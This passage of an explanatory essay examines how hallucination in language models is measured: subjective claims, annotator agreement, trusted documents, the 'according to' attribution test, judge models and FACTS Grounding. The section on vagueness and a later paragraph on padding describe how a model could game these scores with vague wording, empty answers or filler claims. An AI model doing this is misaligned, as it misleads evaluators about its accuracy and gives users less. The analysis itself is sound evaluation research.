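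The rule makes sense for a business that is responsible for every description it publishes. A hotel chain may not want its chatbot to advertise an 18-square-meter room as spacious. But the rule works badly for a traveler who asks which of three hotels sounds nicest, because any useful answer will contain an evaluation that no document states. The hallucination rate would then include both invented opening dates and the advice the traveler asked for.

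A penalty can also be partial. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots and a scoring procedure, VERIFY, that checks answers against the web. A language model splits each answer into small units and labels them by type. The scoring leaves out questions, instructions and disclaimers but keeps potentially subjective statements, such as one that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". The bandwidths are 448 and 360 gigabytes per second, so whether the statement is true depends on what counts as small. The model then searches Google, refining its query over five rounds, and labels each remaining unit as supported, unsupported (meaning that the evidence contradicts it) or undecidable.

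Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combine the labels in a hallucination score:

*H* = (*US* + 0.5 × *UD*) / √*V*

Here *US* is the number of unsupported units, *UD* the number of undecidable units, and *V* the number of units checked. The weight of 0.5 was chosen after two annotators examined 570 undecidable units and judged 57% of them factual on average. The share varied by model, from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o, so a single weight is harsher on GPT-4o than on Llama 3.1 405B.

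If the hotel document were the only evidence, the year, "spacious" and "charming" would all be undecidable, and *H* would be 0.5 × 3 / √4 = 0.75. Because of the square root, an answer four times as long with the same mix of claims would score 1.5, so *H* is not a percentage.

To compare models, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues mainly use *factual precision*, the share of units that the evidence supports, so an undecidable unit lowers the score as much as a false one. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of contradicted units than the smaller 70B model, but it scored 68.6% to the 70B model's 70.1% because it had more undecidable ones. The researchers read the 30 cases with the widest gaps and found that the larger model used more words such as "solid" and "well-known". For example, both models recommended the same guidebook to the Debian operating system. The 70B model called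 it a guidebook of Debian basics, which VERIFY labeled supported, while the 405B model called it "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics, which VERIFY labeled undecidable.

A separate classifier marked 9.4% of the larger model's units as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller model's. That difference is about as large as the gap in precision, so the larger model could have lost its lead because of its style, specifically its adjectives, but 30 hand-picked cases can't establish this.

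### Accepting looser evidence

Some companies can't drop subjective claims because their customers pay for them. Cresta sells software that answers managers' questions about calls to their contact centers, such as why customers chose a particular plan. The answers are interpretations that the transcripts rarely state outright. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) developed instructions for checking these answers, both for people and for *judge models*, which are language models that label another model's answers. The instructions for judge models split the example "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims with different standards of evidence.

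| Claim | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|
| There was a delivery | An explicit mention or reference |
| The delivery was slow | A loose fit with the context |
| The customer was annoyed | Minimal implicit evidence, such as a sign of negative feeling |
| The slow delivery was what annoyed the customer | Explicit evidence, or an inference from what the customer said or did |

"Slow" and "annoyed" need lenient treatment for different reasons. "Slow" depends on a standard of speed. Whether the customer was annoyed is an objective fact about the customer's mind, but a transcript gives only clues to it. The standard for the last claim, about what caused the annoyance, is very lenient. If a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, the judge model is told to conclude that the delay caused the annoyance, even though a rude courier could also have caused it.

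An evaluator following these steps might accept the hotel's guest rating of 8.1 as implicit evidence of charm, and 18 square meters as a loose fit with "spacious", which gives a rate of 25%. But an instruction to check "loosely" sets no threshold. A room of 18 square meters may seem spacious to a guest used to business hotels in Tokyo but not to one used to American motels. An evaluator who agrees with the second guest gets a rate of 50%.

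Shin and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of items on which the annotators agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.28 when the annotators relied on their own idea of "factual" and 0.58 when they followed the guidelines. It reached 0.82 only after Shin and colleagues removed the claims they considered inherently ambiguous (31 about sentiment and 53 about relations such as causes), leaving 410.

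One of the ambiguous claims was that a customer felt frustrated. The customer had said "I'm concerned" about a membership card that had not arrived, and annotators disagreed about whether concern implied frustration. The guidelines succeeded in doubling the agreement, but the further rise to 0.82 was inevitable once the disputed claims were removed. That rise is weak evidence of how well people would agree on the answers Cresta's customers receive, which include disputed claims.

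On the 410 remaining claims, the best judge model, OpenAI's o1, reached an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that deserved a flag with the share of bad claims that the judge caught. Replacing a one-line instruction with the full steps and written reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.83 to 0.76. Shin and colleagues had adjusted the wording only for o1, so the other models might have done better with instructions suited to them.

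### Keeping the disagreement

All of these rules give each claim a single verdict. An evaluator can instead ask several people and keep the spread of their answers, because some disagreement is informative. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term *human label variation* for disagreement between annotators that comes from a legitimate source, such as ambiguity or a difference in viewpoint, and not simply from error.

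Some of the best evidence that disagreement between raters isn't only noise comes from work on entailment, the relation that tests of faithfulness rely on. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had about 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs, using a sliding scale to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, but for about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters fitted the ratings better than one. The disagreements also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings or gave raters more context.

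Suppose ten people read the hotel document, and three accept "spacious" while six accept "charming". A majority vote would reject the first and accept the second, giving a rate of 50%. Averaging the share of people who reject each claim gives (0 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 4, or 52.5%. The evaluator could also report a rate for each person. If everyone who accepted "spacious" also accepted "charming", three people would have a rate of 25%, three would have 50% and four would have 75%. This list of ten rates is the most informative result, and it is close to what relativists about taste would recommend, but someone would have to reduce it to one number before using it to rank two systems.

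Someone also has to choose the ten people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) made this choice explicit for detecting toxic comments. Its system predicts how each annotator would label a comment, and the user specifies whose predicted votes should count, for instance by setting the mix of ages or genders on the jury. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. For hotel reviews, a jury of budget travelers would probably judge "spacious" differently from a jury of business travelers.

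Collecting several labels for each claim has two main practical drawbacks. Ten labels cost ten times as much as one, and labels may differ because some annotators weren't paying attention. Most of the crowd workers in Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel highlights failed the attention checks, so disagreement among their labels would mostly have reflected how carefully they read.

### Can people and models tell which claims are subjective?

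A rule that applies only to subjective claims is no more reliable than the sorting of claims into subjective and factual. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 US adults to classify five factual statements, which evidence could prove or disprove, and five opinions, all on topics in the news. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% all five opinions. That is a demanding standard, since someone who is right about each statement three times out of four will get all five right only about a quarter of the time. But the errors were systematic, because both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a statement factual if it favored their own side. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, gave US adults a similar test with twelve statements, and nearly half did no better than guessing.

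Trained annotators do better, although they still disagree fairly often.

| Question | Labelers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence from a political speech contain a verifiable fact? (Ni and colleagues) | Two experts | 0.69 |
| Does a COVID-19 tweet contain one? (Ni and colleagues) | Two experts | 0.58 |
| Is a unit of a chatbot's answer verifiable and self-contained? (Fatahi Bayat and colleagues) | Two annotators per answer | 0.53 |
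| Does web evidence support the unit? (Fatahi Bayat and colleagues) | Two annotators per answer | 0.57 |

The two figures from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cover the same 4,467 units. Their annotators agreed about as well on whether a unit was true as on whether it was checkable. They gave the same truth label 85.9% of the time, but because most units were labelled true, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement gives the figure of 0.57.

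Ni and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 816 sentences from political speeches. They prompted it in three ways: to answer directly, to pull out the factual part of the sentence and reason about it, and to weigh arguments for both answers. They combined the results by vote. GPT-4 matched the final labels on 86.3% of sentences, while the experts averaged 92.8%. Answering "verifiable" every time would have scored 64%. On the half of the sentences where GPT-4's votes were unanimous, it matched 98.5% of the labels and the experts matched 94.9%. On the rest, GPT-4 matched 74.6% and the experts matched 90.8%. The comparison favors the experts, because they settled the final labels by discussing their disagreements. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better.

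Ni and colleagues describe some of the sentences that divided the experts. After debate, they labeled "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" verifiable, because anyone can see whether a government repairs roads. They labeled a governor's description of a vaccination plan as an "outrageous breach of our federal law" unverifiable, because it named no legal provision and people interpret the law differently. A lawyer might object that courts decide whether plans break the law. Dropping the governor's claim from a hallucination test would mean treating a legal question as subjective.

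### Do labelers disagree more about subjective claims?

Another argument for dropping subjective claims is that labelers agree more on the remaining claims. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this, using 800 claims from peer reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Some claims were objective, such as that a paper lacked a comparison with a particular method. Others were judgments of novelty or significance. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the discussion between each paper's authors and reviewers and independently labeled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. A person settled the disagreements.

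The models disagreed on 184 of the 444 objective claims (41.4%) and 136 of the 356 subjective claims (38.2%). If both types were equally hard, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in three, so the result is not evidence that objective claims are harder. It does count against the idea that disagreement is mainly a problem with subjective claims. Dropping every subjective claim would have raised the disagreement rate from 40% to 41.4%.

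Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that an objective claim may depend on one detail in a long manuscript, so two labelers who find different passages will reach different conclusions. This explanation doesn't fit well, because for these labels the models read the discussion, not the manuscript. They also suggest, more plausibly, that a vague claim gives labelers less to disagree about, and that both tend to choose "partially supported" or "not determined". If so, some of the agreement on subjective claims comes from labelers choosing noncommittal labels.

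They also compared the benchmark's labels with the consensus of two human annotators on 300 claims. The labels matched on 90.5% of the objective claims and 90.1% of the subjective ones. This is weaker support for automatic labeling than it seems, because a person had already decided the cases on which the models disagreed. But the comparison again shows almost no difference between the two types of claim.

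Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested five models, each with four ways of searching the manuscript, on one set of claims with clear labels and another from which they had filtered out subjective claims. Accuracy was lower on the filtered set in 14 of the 20 combinations. The two sets also differ in their mix of labels, so the results don't show that filtering made the task harder, but they give no sign that filtering made it easier.

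The labels depended much more on which text the models read than on the type of claim. The same two models labeled the 800 claims again, using the manuscript instead of the discussion, and a person again settled their disagreements. The new labels matched the old ones on only 175 claims.

The study used a language model to sort the claims into objective and subjective, and sorting mistakes would hide a real difference between the types. The labelers were also models, and the two may share habits that people don't have. They judged whether claims were supported, so they could agree that a paper's authors conceded a reviewer's point about novelty without agreeing on whether the paper is novel. The study therefore shows that labelers can apply a support label about as consistently to subjective claims as to objective ones, but not that they would agree on the evaluations themselves.

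Shin and colleagues' rise in agreement from 0.58 to 0.82 doesn't show that removing subjective claims helps either, because they removed the claims that annotators could not agree on. Removing disputed claims raises agreement whatever the claims are about, but removing subjective claims raises it only if those are the disputed ones, and in peer reviews they mostly weren't.

### Vagueness as a way to a lower score

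Dropping subjective claims also lets a model lower its measured hallucination rate without becoming more accurate. Suppose the model isn't sure when the hotel opened, so it writes "long-established" instead of "opened in 1998". Under the standard that excludes "Birmingham is small", this claim can't be checked, so the evaluator drops it along with "spacious" and "charming". That leaves only the number of rooms, and the rate falls from 50% to 0%, even though the reader has learned less and the new claim may be false. The rate would have stayed at 75% under the strict rule, and at 25% under the lenient rule unless the evaluator found some hint of the hotel's age in the document.

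If *u* of *n* claims are unsupported, replacing one of them with a vague claim that the evaluator drops changes the rate from *u*/*n* to (*u* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With 2 unsupported claims out of 10, the rate falls from 20% to 11%. Replacing a supported claim instead raises it to 22%. Vagueness therefore lowers the rate only where the model is likely to be wrong, so a model needs some estimate of its own uncertainty to benefit from it.

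Being less specific is often the honest thing to do. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes *selective abstraction*, in which a system scores its confidence in each piece of text and makes the text more general if the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold gives more reliable answers with less detail. "Opened in the 1990s" is a good replacement for "opened in 1998" because it is more likely to be true and a fact-checker could still show it to be false. "Long-established" avoids the risk of error by giving no date. Both replacements tend to lower a hallucination rate that excludes uncheckable claims, but the second does so more reliably.

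According to the same work, some evaluations have the opposite bias, because graders are told to prefer the more specific answer whether or not the model was sure of it. This encourages a model to guess a year.

The incentive to be vague matters most when developers train a model on such a score. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train models to write more accurate long answers. Each correct claim adds 0.4 points and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. The whole answer receives −1 if an automatic check finds that its claims are not relevant, objective and independently verifiable enough. Liu and Wang added this check because uncheckable claims made the reward noisy. They do not report a model that learned to be vague in order to score well, so the incentive is a reasonable inference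 from the arithmetic.

A model trained to pass such a check would presumably learn to avoid calling a hotel charming, even for a user who wants a charming hotel. Counting subjective claims as hallucinations has a similar effect. A model can also easily get a low score in Mastra's tool by giving an empty answer, which counts as having zero hallucinations.

An evaluator who drops subjective claims can reveal vagueness by reporting how many were dropped. The original hotel answer would then have a hallucination rate of 50% on two claims, with two dropped, and the vaguer answer would have a rate of 0% on one claim, with three dropped. A reader could see that most of the second answer went unchecked, but not whether the three dropped claims were evasions or advice the user wanted.

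## Why do evaluators treat a supplied document as true, and how do they score against it?

Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that breakfast starts at seven. The claim is specific and objective, but an evaluator has to contact the hotel to check it, and again whenever the hours change. Evaluators of grounded question answering usually treat the document that the chatbot received as true, without checking it, and judge only whether the answer follows from it. Such a document is a *trusted context*. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper about a commercial tool for evaluating RAG systems, makes this assumption explicit by listing "context as the source of truth" as part of its test data.

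### Reasons for trusting the document

When evaluators treat the supplied context as true, they can check an answer by comparing it with that text. An annotator with the hotel's fact sheet doesn't need to know anything about hotels or decide whom to believe. By contrast, Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as truth according to "credible sources on the internet", so someone has to decide which sources are credible.

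Comparing two texts can still take some work. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. An annotator has to add the numbers and know that these films make up the trilogy. But most comparisons are quick. With practice, the paper's trained annotators took an average of 73 seconds to rate a chatbot's reply and 264 seconds to rate a news summary. They also agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four datasets. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' annotators agreed less when they checked claims against the web, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

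Comparing texts is also cheap. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) tested five ways of finding documents for 250 biomedical questions, and also had the model answer without documents. They spent about $11 on OpenAI's models for the whole experiment, less than a cent for each of the 1,500 answers. Establishing correct answers takes more labor. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had three people check each answer to one set of 2,104 short factual questions against the web, and discarded questions for which they found no supporting Wikipedia page. Stored answers also don't cover new questions. Sardana (2025) points out in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* that a tool that checks a chatbot's replies in real time has no correct answers to consult.

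Scoring against a supplied document saves work, but it measures faithfulness rather than factuality, and this is easy to forget. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy, uses faithfulness to test a model "without relying on ground-truth answers", yet describes the result as the model's ability "not to hallucinate and be truthful".

Private documents provide a different argument for treating the supplied text as true, because there may be no outside authority to consult. If a company's policy gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, the policy itself sets the deadline, so an answer that is faithful to the policy is also factual. This argument is weaker for documents that only report facts. For example, anyone can use a map to check a hotel fact sheet's claim that the beach is five minutes away on foot.

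Finally, evaluators can leave responsibility for the document's truth to whoever supplied it. Rashkin and colleagues assume that a real system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. This is reasonable when a user uploads a contract and asks what it says, because the user wants to know that even if the contract contains a mistake. But in RAG the user usually supplies only the question, and the company that runs the chatbot chooses the documents it can search. A faithfulness score therefore does not count errors in the company's own files against it.

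*AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating language models, warns that in banking a grounded answer can be based on a "stale, unauthorized, or misattributed source". Its additional checks include whether the documents were current when the decision was made, whether the user was allowed to see them, and whether the citations exist. These checks make it safer to trust the context, but a current, authorized and correctly cited document can still be wrong.

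### Lynx and the wrong answers that pass

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) give an early and unusually clear statement of the assumption in *Lynx*. Lynx is a judge model that the company Patronus AI trained to detect hallucinations in RAG systems. Ravi and colleagues leave factuality out of its scope because users' documents may conflict with outside sources. If the fact sheet says that breakfast starts at seven and a travel website says eight, an evaluator who consulted both would have to choose between them. This is a good reason to pick one reference, but the case for picking the document has to rest on the other arguments, such as the user's interest in what the document says.

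Ravi and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the answer is wrong or the context has nothing to do with the question. Suppose a guest asks when a chain's Lisbon hotel opened, and the system retrieves a page about its Porto hotel, which opened in 1998. The answer "The Porto hotel opened in 1998" would count as faithful, even though it is useless to the guest.

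An answer of just "1998" is harder to classify. As a reply to the guest's question, it means that the Lisbon hotel opened in 1998, which the page does not support. Ravi and colleagues require support for the answer "when contextualized by the question", so it should fail by their standard. An evaluator therefore has to work out what an answer asserts before checking it.

To test Lynx and its rivals, Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 examples, each with a question, a context, an answer and a label. Two of its six sources already contained hallucinated answers. For the other four, they used GPT-4o to change a correct answer slightly so that it conflicted with the context. In one example, the context describes a football game in which the Kansas City Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal,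 and the altered answer is the Rams.

Annotators checked 50 examples from each of the four altered sources, with 94% agreement. Sardana later used those four in a comparison of detection tools but left out the other two because of "prevalent annotation errors". That criticism calls for some caution because the comparison's code is in a repository owned by Cleanlab, which sells a rival to Lynx. If the criticism is right, trusting the context doesn't guarantee reliable labels.

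### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues define more exactly what it means for a document to support an answer, in a standard they call *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). It starts with the *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, although it was false in 2010 and true in 2021. "He was 25 years old" fails because a reader can't tell who "he" is.

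A standalone proposition *s*, interpreted at time *t*, is attributable to a source *P* if and only if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept the statement "According to *P*, *s*." Suppose *P* is a passage that says George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released the album *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. A hearer would accept "According to the passage, Harrison was 25 when he released *Wonderwall Music*", although the passage never gives his age.

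Chatbots rarely write in standalone propositions, so the full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies the source *P* along with its sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in the context of the conversation.
3. When someone spells out its meaning in full, the result is a standalone proposition.
4. That proposition is attributable to *P*.

Rashkin and colleagues call the spelled-out version an *explicature*. If a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the chatbot replies "25 years old", the explicature is "Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Questions and commands fail the third condition, since they don't state anything.

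Annotators apply the definition in two stages. In the first, they see the conversation and the reply but not the source, and say whether they can interpret everything in the reply. A reply that begins "he and john c. Reilly sang all the songs" fails if nothing in the conversation shows who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because annotators who can see it tend to use it to repair an unclear reply. In the second stage, annotators see the source and say whether it fully supports the reply, by asking themselves whether they could put "according to the document" in front of it.

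A reply fails if it contains even one detail that the document doesn't support. If the document says that the New York subway opened in 1904, for example, a reply that says "late 1904" fails. But annotators must ignore "whether the underlying source document is correct or trustworthy".

The two stages produce two rates, and the second covers only replies that passed the first. Rashkin and colleagues tested a small version of T5, an early Google language model, with and without training on the task. Annotators could interpret only 43% of the untrained model's replies, compared with 99% of the trained model's. Among the interpretable replies, the source fully supported similar shares, 82.6% for the untrained model and 87.9% for the trained one. About 36% of all the untrained model's replies therefore passed both stages, compared with about 87% of the trained model's.

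A good reply can also fail the test. In one dataset of conversations, people wrote example replies with a Wikipedia passage in front of them, and only 16% of these replies passed. The writers often added their own thoughts and experiences, such as having parents from Kentucky, which made the conversation livelier but had no support in the passage.

### Making "the hotel is charming" checkable

The "according to" test avoids the problem of subjective claims. Suppose a travel guide calls a hotel charming, and a chatbot that has read the guide tells a guest, "The hotel is charming." The annotator considers "According to the guide, the hotel is charming", which anyone can confirm by reading the guide. In effect, the annotator has replaced a claim about the hotel with a claim about what the guide says, just as an evaluator might replace "the breakfast is delicious" with "guests praised the breakfast".

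If the guide doesn't mention charm, the claim fails. Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines include a similar case, in which a chatbot says that Louis XIV "was a very good person". Under the guidelines, the reply fails because it states an opinion that the document does not support.

The two claims still differ, and the guest sees only the one about the hotel, without the words "according to the guide". Evaluators also drop those words when they check breakfast hours, but a reliable guide makes a claim about the hours likely to be true. A guide can be a reliable source for its own opinions, and the guest may still disagree with them.

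Under the guidelines, a summary can also be rated fully attributable when it repeats an opinion without saying whose it is. In one example, a news article reports that a convicted murderer tried to carve "666" into his forehead but, "in a phenomenal case of idiocy", used a mirror, so the numbers came out backwards. The summary repeats the phrase without saying that it comes from the article, so a reader can't tell that the insult was the journalist's.

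If a guide charges hotels for a listing, a guest who isn't told that the praise came from the guide can't discount it. If another guide calls the same hotel shabby, "the hotel is charming" and "the hotel is shabby" would each pass when checked against its own source, but a chatbot that asserted both would confuse people. A useful answer would be "One guide calls the hotel charming and another calls it shabby."

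An evaluator could require an answer to name the source of any evaluative claim, so that "the guide calls the hotel charming" passes and "the hotel is charming" fails. Both pass under AIS, so training a model on the score would not teach it to say whose opinion it is repeating. To apply the stricter rule, annotators or models would first have to identify the evaluative claims, which they do imperfectly.

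### From an answer to a score

Suppose a document says that a hotel has 40 rooms and a single pool, in the garden. A chatbot answers, "It has 40 rooms and a rooftop pool, and it opened in 1998."

The evaluator first decides which text counts as the context. *AuditKIT* uses the passages that the system retrieved or, if the system doesn't return them, the passages stored in the test dataset. These two sets of passages can lead to different scores. If the system failed to find a page that gives the opening year, the retrieved passages don't support "1998", but the dataset passages may.

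The next step is to split the answer into claims, usually with a language model. The three claims in this answer are that the hotel has 40 rooms, that it has a rooftop pool, and that it opened in 1998. Each claim must name the hotel, since "it opened in 1998" doesn't identify what opened. Splitting can hide some errors, because a document may support each sentence of a summary even though the sentences mislead together, for instance if the summary changes the order of events. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators rate whole summaries.

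The evaluator then tests whether the context entails each claim. The context entails the claim about the number of rooms, contradicts the one about the rooftop pool, and neither supports nor contradicts the one about the opening year. The share of bad claims is 67% if unsupported claims count as bad and 33% if only contradicted claims do.

Bal and Puhan's experiment shows how badly the second rule can go wrong. Their model's average faithfulness score was 0.978 when it answered without documents and 0.893 to 0.902 when it had them. They explain that the scoring tool, DeepEval, checks for conflicts with the context, and an empty context can't conflict with anything. But they define faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim in the answer. By that definition, every factual claim in the answers without documents should have failed.

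A judge model now usually assigns the labels. It can be a general model given written instructions or a model trained for the task. Vectara trained one for its leaderboard of hallucination rates, which it has run since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Under the instructions for Lynx, which Sardana reproduces, an answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information to it. Vectara's model gives a probability that the answer is consistent with the context. In Sardana's example, the context is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and the score is 0.3. The answer could easily be true, but the context doesn't entail it.

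The judge may also be the model that wrote the answer. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o-mini for both roles and acknowledge this as a limitation, since a model may overlook its own mistakes or prefer its own phrasing.

### Rates by claim and by answer

Finally, evaluators combine the labels into a score. Suppose two systems each give ten answers with ten claims in each, and each system makes ten unsupported claims in total.

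| | Rate by claim | Rate by answer |
|---|---|---|
| One unsupported claim in each of the ten answers | 10% | 100% |
| All ten unsupported claims in a single answer | 10% | 10% |

Every user of the first system gets a mostly sound answer with one fault. Nine out of ten users of the second system get a faultless answer, and the tenth gets one in which no claim is supported. The rate by claim is the same for both systems. The rate by answer differs, but it counts an answer with one fault the same as an answer with ten.

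Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If each claim is unsupported with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1.5% and *n* = 18, this is about 24%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that used GPT-5 to answer questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The system's answers averaged 17.9 claims, and its hallucination rate was 1.5% by claim and 20.1% by answer. The rate by answer would matter to a lawyer who needs to rely on every statement in an answer.

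The choice can also change which system looks better. Das and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, with the same keyword search.

| | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims per answer | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Rate by claim, as published | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Rate by claim, with all answers pooled | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Rate by answer | 30.9% | 20.1% |

GPT-4 has a lower published rate than Mixtral by claim but a much higher rate by answer. The pooled rates come from Das and colleagues' counts of 63 bad claims for GPT-4 and 43 for Mixtral, across 149 answers each. Their published rates appear to be averages of the rate for each answer, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer. Pooling all the claims gives Mixtral the slightly lower rate, though the two models are nearly level on either calculation. "The share of claims that are hallucinated"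 is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says how it was averaged.

Das and colleagues also report rates that count only contradicted claims. For several systems, these rates are higher than those that also count unsupported claims. This would be impossible if both came from the same labels, so the contradiction-only rates are hard to interpret.

Some evaluators set a threshold instead. The tool RAGAS calculates the share of supported claims in an answer. To compare Lynx with it, Ravi and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated only if that share was below 50%, so an answer with five unsupported claims out of ten would pass.

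Each method has a weakness that a model could exploit. Padding an answer with safe statements lowers the rate by claim. If one claim in five is unsupported, adding five claims copied from the document cuts the rate from 20% to 10%. A model could lower the rate by answer by saying very little, though not by padding.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark *FACTS Grounding* (2024) scores whole answers and is designed to stop models from scoring higher by saying little. It has 1,719 examples. Of these, 860 are public and 859 are kept private so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. Each example consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 20,000 words), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. About half the documents concern medicine or law, and the rest concern technology, finance or retail.

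*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses requests written by people and documents taken from the web. Outside authorities exist for most of the documents' subjects, so the argument from private documents doesn't apply. But a model must still follow the document, even if it conflicts with information the model learned in training. The writers also had to avoid requests that called for creative work, expert knowledge, complex reasoning, or interpretation of a text's tone or its author's intentions. This excluded many requests whose answers would be hard to label, so the benchmark provides little evidence about them.

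Judge models assess each answer twice. In the eligibility check, they decide whether the answer deals with the request. If a user asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the supplied report but ineligible, because it gives no reasons. An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate. The check is lenient, because an answer is disqualified only if all three judges reject it. It lowered models' scores by only 1% to 5%.

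An answer passes the grounding check only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. For two of the three judges, Jacovi and colleagues chose instructions that exempt opinions, greetings and questions. Those two judges should therefore accept "the hotel is charming" even if the document never mentions charm, whereas AIS would fail it.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's answers it accepts, and the final score is the average of the three. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tended to score their own answers higher, by 3.23% on average.

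To choose the instructions, they tried seven versions with each judge on 402 answers that people had already labeled. They compared the versions by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected answers. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because people had accepted well over 80% of the answers, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by accepting everything. The best versions reached a macro-F1 of about 70 out of 100.

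| Judge, with its best instructions | Accepted answers that people had rejected | Rejected answers that people had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

These error rates can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are fully grounded. If the judges make errors at the rates in the table, Gemini would accept about 87 answers, Claude 80 and GPT-4o 73. The average is 80, which happens to be right. If a second model has only 60 grounded answers, its average would be 71, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as 9. The better model would still score higher, provided the judges make errors at the same rates for both.

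Google DeepMind (2025) made the benchmark part of a larger suite in December. The other three parts cover questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions that require a web search. They use stored answers or lists of facts as the reference, so only a quarter of the overall score depends on a trusted document. Cheng and colleagues kept the benchmark's examples but revised the judges' instructions and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

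On a new set of 320 labeled answers, both new judges reached a macro-F1 of about 65. That is lower than the 70 in the first validation, but the three old judges, using the original instructions, scored only 53 to 60 on the new set. The new answers may have been harder to judge. The earlier scores may also have been inflated, because whichever of seven versions scores best on one set of answers is likely to score lower on another.

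The new judges are better than the old ones on the same answers, but they still make many errors. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 51% of the answers people had rejected, and GPT-5 about 32%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected 17% of the answers people had accepted, and GPT-5 rejected 27%. At those rates, a model with 80 grounded answers out of 100 would score about 71%, and one with 60 would score about 64%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to 7.

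## Does the document settle which sentences it supports?

Researchers calculate a judge model's error rate by treating people's labels as correct. But people who accept the same document as true can still disagree about which sentences it supports. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give an example from golf. According to a news article, Jack Nicklaus got his first green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. A model's summary of the article states that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters gives its winner a green jacket will find the summary well supported, but readers unfamiliar with golf will see no connection between the jackets and the tournament.

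The "according to" test doesn't settle this case because it depends on what a generic hearer would accept, and Rashkin and colleagues don't specify how much that hearer knows about golf.

### Separating the document from outside knowledge

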